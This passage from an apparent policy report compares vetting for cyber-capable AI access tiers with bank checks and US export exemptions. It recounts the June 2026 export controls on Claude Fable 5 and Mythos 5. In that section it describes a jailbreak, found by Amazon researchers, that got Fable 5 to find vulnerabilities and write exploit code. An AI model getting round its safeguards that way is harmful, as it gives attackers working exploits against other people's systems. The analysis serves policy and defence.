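With the original numbers, even perfect vetting would leave 9 hijacked accounts. Cutting the hijacking rate by 90% would leave 5 bad accounts in total, and might well be easier. Hijacking is the larger source of bad accounts whenever its yearly rate is above about 0.04%, or one account in 2,400. If malicious applicants were ten times as common, vetting would matter more than preventing hijacking.

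The last row is probably the most realistic for organisations. A provider vets a company once, but thieves can target any of its staff, and Defense Access has no default limit on users.

Repeated applications would weaken vetting. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, about 10 of the 20 malicious applicants would get in within three tries. In practice the chance would change between attempts, because a reviewer can look at the earlier file, but the applicant also learns which evidence to improve.

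Counting accounts leaves out how long the access lasts. If a hijacker keeps an account for a week before someone notices, while a malicious customer stays for the full year, the hijackers have about 66 days of access in total and the four malicious customers have 1,460. By that measure vetting looks far more important, but a week is long enough for a serious attack. GPT‑6.2 Astra needed only hours to get through AISI's simulated network. Some account thieves, though, will want only free computing time and never notice the exemption.

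Rejecting 499 honest applicants, about 31 for every malicious applicant stopped, is a major drawback. Those applicants are left with the public models, whose safeguards block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A rejection is also weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, since only 3% of those rejected in this example are.

### Why approved users need stronger logins

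A thief can get past ordinary multi-factor login by tricking someone into typing a password and a one-time code into a fake page, then passing both to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant login prevents this because the user's device or security key responds only to the genuine site and never transmits its secret.

In April, OpenAI launched an optional setting that protects against account takeover, described in its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). Individual members of its trusted access scheme must now turn the setting on and register a physical security key before they can start the identity check. A passkey (a login secret that replaces a password) does not qualify if it is stored on a phone or in a password manager. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than the date given in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys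 for trusted cyber access*.

OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password on such an account or remove the setting, so a thief cannot get in by deceiving them. Someone who loses their keys can use a saved recovery key, but must wait 48 hours to complete recovery. A member who turns the setting off can lose the exemption and must then verify their identity again.

The rules for organisations rely more on trust. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their staff already used phishing-resistant login. Daybreak Red customers must now also enforce single sign-on, which puts staff logins under the employer's control. By default, the GPT‑6 Cyber API accepts connections only from approved network addresses.

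Programs also need credentials. An API key works like a password for software, and anyone who copies it can use the account. Replacing keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires, limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant login there too.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposed the differential access described earlier, goes further. For higher-risk models, it suggests developers might allow logins only from secured terminals inside controlled facilities. It also suggests approval could require regular renewal, or end once the defender finishes a particular job, such as patching one piece of software. Either would limit how long a mistaken approval lasts.

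### The comparison with banks

Governments require banks to run "know your customer" checks to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks ask for government identification and may also review a customer's past transactions. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers vet users who want dual-use capabilities in a similar way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends such checks for researchers like virologists, who would gain access to these capabilities after verification and could lose it if they tried to jailbreak the model.

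The comparison with banks works well for the first step, since Persona's check is much like the one a bank does when someone opens an account. It works less well for judging an applicant's purpose, because a bank may have years of payments to examine, while an AI company may have no history for a new customer.

Financial checks have a mixed record at best. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards expect such firms to identify their clients. In 48% of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. The experiment did not test banks, but it matters for AI programmes because they accept a business registration as evidence. A genuine registration number may belong to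 a company whose real owner nobody has identified.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The estimate is rough because nobody can observe the total directly. It reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, and it does not include criminals whom identity checks deterred from opening an account.

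## Standing exemptions in export licensing

Vetting every transaction is slow, so US export officials have also created standing exemptions, which let many exports go ahead without separate licences. Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, officials trust named companies to receive approved goods. By contrast, a licence exception for cybersecurity tools, issued in 2021, covers most recipients as long as the tools serve a permitted purpose.

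### Approving a recipient once

BIS tightened its controls on exports to China in June 2007. Exporters now needed a licence for about 20 kinds of product that had not required one before, including certain lasers and aircraft engines, if they knew the buyer intended a military use. The same rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), created the VEU programme to make sales to civilian buyers easier. International Government Contractor's *Proceed With Caution!* (2007), a legal analysis published that July, described the programme as a carrot for exporters facing the new restrictions.

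BIS also hoped to free its officials from reviewing every sale to familiar companies so they could look more closely at unfamiliar ones.

A Chinese company could apply on its own behalf, or an exporter could apply for it. The application listed the goods the company wanted and the sites that would receive them, and disclosed the company's owners and any links to the Chinese government or military. The company also certified that it would use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records and admit US officials for on-site reviews.

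According to a 2008 GAO report, Commerce Department staff assessed these applications by examining the company's export history, looking for signs of past violations, considering whether the goods suited its business and consulting the intelligence agencies. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then voted. Approval had to be unanimous, but a simple majority could revoke it.

VEU status belongs to the buyer, whereas an ordinary licence belongs to the American exporter. The buyer becomes directly responsible for meeting the programme's requirements. Exporters had to report their shipments only once a year.

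### The first five companies

In October 2007, BIS approved Applied Materials China, the chipmaker SMIC, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC Electronics, National Semiconductor and BHA Aerocomposite Parts. These five had received 18% of licensed US exports to China in 2006, by value. Commerce expected that five more approvals could raise the share to 40%. The idea was attractive because a few decisions could replace a large part of the licensing work. Officials visited none of the five before approving them, because they already knew them from years of licence applications.

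*In China We Trust?* (2008), a report by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which opposes the spread of weapons, argued that two of the five companies should have failed the review. It traced the majority ownership of Hua Hong NEC, through a chain of companies, to China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate that also made military equipment. The US Justice Department had called one of the conglomerate's subsidiaries a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army", and the State Department had punished another in 2006 under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. The other company, BHA, was partly owned by AVIC I, a state-owned maker of fighters and nuclear-capable bombers whose trading arm was under US sanctions.

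This evidence concerned the two companies' owners and sister firms, and did not show that either company had diverted anything. But the Wisconsin Project explained that a trusted company could order more than it needed and pass the surplus to a military affiliate. An ordinary licence caps the quantity, whereas VEU status gave access to what the group called "virtually unlimited quantities". BIS might learn of the shipments only from an annual report, long after the goods were in use, and the only penalty might be the loss of VEU status.

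Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008) accepted the criticism of Hua Hong NEC but doubted the case against BHA. AVIC I owned only a third of BHA, a joint venture, and two American companies, Boeing and Hexcel, owned the rest. The Wisconsin Project had treated their ownership as a further warning sign because both had paid fines over alleged export violations. The blog replied that none of the violations involved illegal exports to the Chinese military, and that American co-owners should make diversion much less likely.

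Mario Mancuso, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, called the ties to sanctioned firms "very, very attenuated", according to The Washington Times (2008). He said the agencies had considered corporate affiliations, used classified information and reached a unanimous decision. He also said nobody could trade in China without dealing with some government affiliate. If so, ownership alone is a poor way to tell safe companies from risky ones, and the programme depends heavily on checking what companies do after approval.

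### Approval before inspection

The department had called on-site reviews critical to the programme, but GAO found in September 2008 that Commerce had no firm arrangement for doing them. In October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's commerce ministry had barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. A 2004 agreement between the two governments covered visits to check licensed goods but didn't mention the new programme.

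Commerce tried to use the 2004 agreement anyway. Doing so required a statement from the Chinese government about the end user, which the VEU rules had deliberately left out. In April 2008, Commerce asked the five companies to obtain these statements voluntarily. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers had gone back to ordinary licences to avoid the extra paperwork.

Commerce also lacked agreed procedures for choosing companies to review and for carrying out the reviews. Its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that it was unclear how the reviews would work.

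The programme had saved little effort by then. Three of the five companies had approval to receive chipmaking equipment or materials, but only one had received any under the programme by June 2008. About 6% of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China since the first approvals were made under the programme, and the rest under licences. A Commerce official also doubted that fewer licences for trusted companies would lead to closer scrutiny of others, because applications were rising every year and the department might need the saved time to keep up.

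GAO recommended suspending the programme until the two governments had agreed on reviews. Commerce objected that the 2004 agreement was sufficient and that the department could write guidance for each review as needed. Three months later, The Washington Times obtained a draft regulation that would have suspended the programme. The draft did not blame the five companies. An official told the newspaper that the programme would "either be fixed or ended" before the administration left office in January 2009.

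The programme was still running in April 2009, when BIS (2009) added a sixth company and reported that exporters had used it to send more than $19 million of goods to China in its first 18 months.

### Exemptions from the chip controls

VEU status became much more valuable in October 2022, when the United States sharply restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions also affected foreign-owned factories in China, including those of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS gave both companies a waiver and extended it the following year by updating their VEU listings, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole, plans to delist Samsung, SK hynix* (2025). In 2007, the status had mostly saved paperwork for buyers with a good chance of getting licences, but now it let a few companies continue to receive equipment that the government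 was trying to keep from most of their Chinese competitors.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also held VEU status for its factory in Nanjing. *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* (Hawkins and Lee, 2025) reports that the U.S. government never published this approval in the Federal Register, its official journal. The public knew of it because TSMC mentioned it in an annual report.

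Some Chinese companies lost their status first. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), issued that December, removed three from the programme, one at its own request. The same rule tightened restrictions on SMIC, one of the original five. SMIC was by then on the Entity List, which names organisations that the government considers a threat to US security or foreign policy interests, and BIS would now deny most licences for it by default. SMIC's case shows that a judgement of trustworthiness can become outdated even if nobody lied on an application. It doesn't prove that approving SMIC in 2007 was a mistake, because US policy on Chinese chipmaking had also changed.

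In August 2025, BIS announced that it was ending VEU status for foreign-owned chip factories in China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the programme a "Biden-era loophole", although the programme dated from 2007 and the complaint was about its 2023 expansion. BIS mainly objected that no American-owned factory had the same privilege, and did not accuse the companies of misusing any goods.

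BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended validated end-user status for Samsung, SK Hynix and a Dalian factory that SK Hynix had bought from Intel, effective 31 December 2025. BIS expected this to add 1,000 licence applications a year. TSMC's Nanjing site had no published listing to amend, so the government told the company separately that its status there would end on the same day.

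All three companies had approval to keep receiving American equipment by the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *Washington approves TSMC chip shipments to China* (2026). TSMC received an annual licence covering its Nanjing factory, and its suppliers do not need licences of their own, as Jin and Lee (2025) report in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*. The annual licence keeps much of the convenience of VEU status, but officials have to reconsider it every year. BIS had also said it would license goods to run existing factories but not to expand or upgrade them.

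### The data-centre version

BIS had meanwhile adapted the programme for AI. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), issued that October, let approved data centres in certain countries receive advanced AI chips without a licence for each shipment. It excluded countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

A data centre's customers can misuse its chips from another country while the chips stay where BIS expects them to be. Chip factories do not pose this problem, so BIS asks for much more in a data centre's application. The operator normally has to list current and potential customers, describe its physical and computer security, and explain how much computing power different uses will require. After approval, it must report to BIS twice a year on the chips it holds, how it is using them and who its customers are. BIS can also forbid the operator to supply computing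 power above set limits to organisations or countries of concern.

The rule also addressed the weakness GAO had found in 2008. An operator's national government must give the United States assurances of safe and secure use, which officials consider before approval. The operator must also agree to on-site reviews to check for misuse of computing power as well as missing chips.

This exemption is the closest of those described here to an AI access tier, because BIS is approving an organisation that will use powerful computing over a long period, often on behalf of others. An AI provider's task is easier because it can usually see how customers use the model, while BIS relies on reports and visits.

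### The control on intrusion software

The second exemption began with a control that turned out to be too broad. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control lists. The term roughly means software designed to evade a computer's defences and then extract data or change how programs run. Governments were concerned about its use for espionage and surveillance.

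The control covered the systems that deliver and command intrusion software and the technology (in export law, roughly the know-how) for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble for researchers. To explain a serious flaw to a software maker, a researcher may need to show how an exploit for it works, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

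BIS published a draft of the US version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections under three headings. Many commenters thought the text described the tools inaccurately and covered far more than its drafters intended. Many expected it to place a heavy licensing burden on transactions that improve security, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. An American who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence before reporting it, even though attackers could already be using it.

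The United States chose not to repair the draft on its own and reopened negotiations with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. The group published three main changes in December 2017:

- The control on hardware and software now refers to "command and control", which describes tools for malicious use more precisely.
- Technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response is exempt.
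- Products limited to basic software updates and upgrades are exempt.

The second change matters most for researchers. It exempts two activities regardless of who carries them out, so no one has to prove they belong to a trusted profession.

### The licence exception for cybersecurity exports

BIS put the revised control into US law in October 2021, along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The rule took effect in March 2022 after a delay, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). The exception remained in US regulations as of August 2026 (eCFR, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*).

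ACE covers the controlled intrusion tools, the related technology and certain systems for monitoring internet traffic. As with other licence exceptions, the exporter decides whether the conditions are met. These depend partly on who the recipient is and where:

| Recipient | Whether ACE applies |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest US restrictions, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
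| Government bodies in countries that raise security or proliferation concerns, such as China | No, with limited exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, for example to help their incident-response teams |
| Private recipients in China, Russia and some other countries | For vulnerability disclosure and incident response; intrusion tools may also go to favoured recipients, such as banks and hospitals |
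| Most other recipients | Yes |

Whatever the export, an exporter cannot use ACE if it "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use the item against a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. "Reason to know" covers exporters who ignore obvious warning signs.

The exception also helps security firms with international staff. Showing a controlled tool to a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export, but ACE's restrictions on private recipients don't apply to deemed exports. A firm can therefore share the tool with a Chinese engineer in its American office, provided the engineer isn't acting for a government on the restricted list and the firm has no reason to expect the tool to be used in an unauthorised attack.

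BIS tried to estimate how many exports would still need a licence. In the existing product categories, it counted 980 shipments in 2020, of which 120 went to countries where ACE would generally be unavailable. The new categories had no shipping records, so BIS estimated their exports from much broader trade figures.

When BIS revised the rule in May 2022, it extended ACE's ban on unauthorised use to an older licence exception for encryption products. Some cybersecurity tools contain encryption, so exporters might otherwise have used that exception to avoid the ban.

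### Trusting a party and trusting a purpose

Both exemptions rely on more than one kind of trust. VEU companies must use their goods for civilian purposes, and ACE excludes many recipients because of where they are or whom they work for. The two exemptions differ in which kind they rely on most, as two cases illustrate.

Suppose an unknown researcher in the United States finds a flaw in a Brazilian company's software and sends the company a detailed explanation. Under the revised rules, the researcher can do this immediately. Under a system based on trusted parties, the researcher, the company or both would first need approval, and the flaw would stay unfixed in the meantime.

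Suppose a respected security firm in Brazil receives a controlled intrusion tool and uses it to break into a competitor. A system that exempts trusted parties would have allowed the export because of the firm's record. ACE would not cover the export if the exporter had reason to expect the attack, but a firm planning one would be unlikely to disclose it. If the exporter honestly suspected nothing, the export was lawful, and no official reviewed it beforehand.

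Trusting a party therefore assumes that past conduct predicts future conduct, that the approved company is sufficiently separate from its owners and affiliates, and that someone can check on the company later. All three assumptions caused problems for the VEU programme. Trusting a purpose assumes that regulators can describe the permitted purpose accurately and that exporters can recognise it. The 2015 draft did not describe it accurately and covered the people it was meant to protect. ACE defines the purpose better, but an exporter still has to judge what a recipient intends.

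ACE has some protection against careless judgement because exporters are legally responsible for their own judgements and risk penalties for export violations. American police can usually reach an American exporter, even if they can't reach a recipient who lied.

### Where AI access tiers fit

AI access tiers are much more like the VEU programme than ACE, because the provider approves a named customer once and requires no new application for each use.

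| | VEU programme | Exception ACE | AI access tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | A company, its sites and a list of goods | Nothing | A person or organisation and a kind of work |
| Main limit on use | Civilian use at approved sites | No use against systems without permission | Authorised security work, with some techniques blocked |
| Who checks later | US officials, through records, reports and visits | US officials, if they investigate | The provider, through monitoring |

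The criticisms of the VEU programme therefore also apply to AI tiers. BIS required applicants to disclose their owners and still faced objections over who those owners were. An AI provider that checked only a company's registration would not even notice such ownership links. The changes at SMIC and the switch to annual licences for TSMC are also good reasons to give AI approvals an expiry date, as *Asymmetry by Design* suggested.

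Purpose matters more in the safeguards for everyone else. A classifier that lets a member of the public ask how to patch a server but blocks a request for an exploit is sorting requests by apparent purpose, without knowing who is asking. Like the 2015 draft, it restricts many defenders because they use the same techniques as attackers. Wassenaar's members responded by exempting disclosure and incident response for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI place similar work in their lowest tiers, but users must still pass an identity check to get the relaxed safeguards.

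The AI companies have a good reason to be stricter. The Wassenaar exemption lets people share what they already know, while a model can produce a working exploit for someone who could not have written it. People can also easily invent a purpose, and may face little risk of prosecution for doing so. But the identity check adds less protection when a request would give an attacker little new ability, and the 2017 amendments are a precedent for dropping it in those cases.

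## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

AI companies normally decide who may use their models and with which safeguards. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government took over part of that decision by requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

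### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval.

At 5:21pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to give access to foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer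 in a lawsuit over the order.

American citizens could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its identity checks for safeguard exemptions did not cover most Fable 5 users, who had never applied for an exemption. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding.

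More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions about the evidence and the legal basis.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not change the restrictions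 on Fable 5.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government could rely on knowing who its users were, as BIS does with a company that has Validated End-User status. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so the government had to rely on that model's safeguards, which it doubted.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal.

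### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on dual-use exports, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain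 countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds require an export, meaning that a controlled item has passed to someone. Lawyers doubted both that a model was a controlled item and that using one counted as receiving it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had never before treated a model as a controlled item in its own right, though its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in January 2025. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has both the weights and the model's design has the whole working model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Lutnick could still have argued that a model is "technology", which export law defines roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. But he did not identify any item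 whose development, production or use requires Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

The argument that access is an export had even weaker support. BIS had said in advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, and all three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code.

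Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce could have defended its position by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. On that view, access gradually gives the model away. The essay responds by comparing the rules for ordinary software. Showing source code to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code, the version that computers run, is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export. Distillation also fits poorly with the government's stated worry that foreign spies would use the model to hack, since they would not need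 a copy to do so.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised another possibility, that each answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the question of access, because the user receives the answer. For a model that writes exploits, the obvious control to apply would be the existing one on technology for developing intrusion software. But licence exception ACE already lets exporters share that technology with most recipients abroad, so this theory would not by itself have justified a restriction on every foreign national. Lutnick's letter also did not mention individual answers.

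The geographical reach was also new. The military-intelligence regulation concerns a specific set of countries, but Lutnick applied it worldwide, to Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. There is a practical case for one, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from almost anywhere.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), but the bill was still pending in late June. It would let BIS control remote use of American goods, software or technology where that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. In a press release, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025), the bill's Senate sponsors acknowledge that the 2018 act does not explicitly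 address remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked the power Lutnick had just used. Even if the bill had been law, officials would have had to show that a model is a controlled item.

Lutnick's letter also did not go through the review that an ordinary licence application gets, in which four departments can examine a request to sell a single radar abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department alone decided to restrict two models worldwide, one of which, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

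### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, lost access to Fable 5 because of the order. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the directive, and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Some of its developers work from Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to keep the model running for Americans.

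According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category Congress has protected from some economic sanctions to keep information flowing across borders.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next company that receives such a letter will have no ruling to cite against that theory.

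### The November rule on remote use of chips

BIS addressed remote access again in November 2026, with a rule about chips. It had long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

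The rule does not treat renting a chip as an export. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies to exporting or transferring the chips themselves, and remote use matters as the chips' end use. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other places. The limit is 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance, equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A licence may also be needed later if a data centre that already has the chips takes on such customers.

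| | June letter to Anthropic | November rule on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Item that needs a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Advanced AI chips and related software and technology |
| Users it is aimed at | All foreign nationals, in any country | Companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| What triggers it | Any access | Knowledge that a data centre will supply such companies above the limit |
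| How the government issued it | A private letter to one company | A published rule, with 60 days for public comment |

This rule has a much stronger legal basis, because a chip is an ordinary controlled item and export law has always taken account of end use. It is also much easier to follow. A data centre operator has to know where its large business customers are headquartered, whereas Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of every user, including those who reached the model through another company's software.

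The same rule formally removed the January 2025 classification for model weights. The US control list therefore has no entry written for AI models, and officials will probably have to send another letter if they want to restrict one again. Mayer Brown suggests that, for models with dangerous abilities, BIS could instead define the technical features that worry it and publish them in an existing temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know the limits.

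### The jailbreak and what it revealed

The government's concern began with a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells Anthropic's models. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When a member of Congress later asked Kessler about that report, he testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

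Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It then tested other models on the same tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small and older models. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result. But government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and by Anthropic's account agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

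The improvement was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, honest users face more interruptions for very little security benefit.

A better argument for the government concerns the risk of jailbreaks in general rather than the particular report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. A foreign intelligence service has the money and patience to look for one, and would not announce its success. An official who believed this might reasonably treat even a minor bypass as a warning.

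This argument is weak because it applied equally on 9 June, when the government had reportedly approved the release. The Amazon report added little to the argument, since every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Officials published no evidence of a more serious bypass, though they may have had classified evidence.

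Politics may also have influenced the decision. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's sources said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the June talks to reduce friction. This doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but outsiders have no good way to tell, because the government made the decision by private letter and published no criteria.

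### Foreign availability

Anthropic replied with an old argument in export control. Under BIS's regulations, "foreign availability" exists when a country can get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. If the control stays in place, American sellers lose business while the buyer can still get a comparable item elsewhere.

In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the House members asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard.

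On a strict reading, most of Anthropic's examples don't count, because GPT‑5.5 and the older Claude models are American and the US government could have restricted them too. But it chose not to, and a Russian officer could use them as easily as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 does count, because it comes from China, the country the government worries about most.

Kimi K2.7 could match what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, but nobody claimed that it could match Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Foreign availability was therefore a good objection to restricting Fable 5 because of that jailbreak, but not to keeping Mythos 5 away from foreign intelligence services. To justify restricting Fable 5 on the same grounds as Mythos 5, the government would have needed evidence that a user could get from Fable 5's abilities to those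 of Mythos 5.

Open-weight models have improved much since then. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, so no provider can monitor its users or cut them off. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

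An order like June's, which was prompted by a few simple vulnerabilities and one exploit, would make even less sense today. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on one test does not show that it could do what GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra did on AISI's simulated network. The strongest American models have also improved, and restrictions on their most dangerous abilities can still keep some capabilities from attackers. How much these restrictions withhold changes with every major American or foreign release, so a finding for or against foreign availability may be out of date within months.

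The same test is useful for access tiers. If a freely downloadable model will do a task, requiring a passport before Claude or GPT will do it inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. It may slow attackers a little, because a hosted model is easier to use than one that needs its own expensive hardware. Anthropic has included a version of the test in the jailbreak rating scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, and the Amazon technique would presumably score low on it. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

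However, if foreign availability lets every developer release whatever a competitor has already released, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Export officials accept this risk for machine tools because a control protects nobody if the buyer can get the tool elsewhere. There is more reason to hesitate with AI models, since an ability that looks harmless by itself may be one step in a longer attack. A provider would need to compare models on whole tasks as well as single answers before deciding that a safeguard no longer serves a purpose.

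### GPT‑5.6 and the voluntary framework

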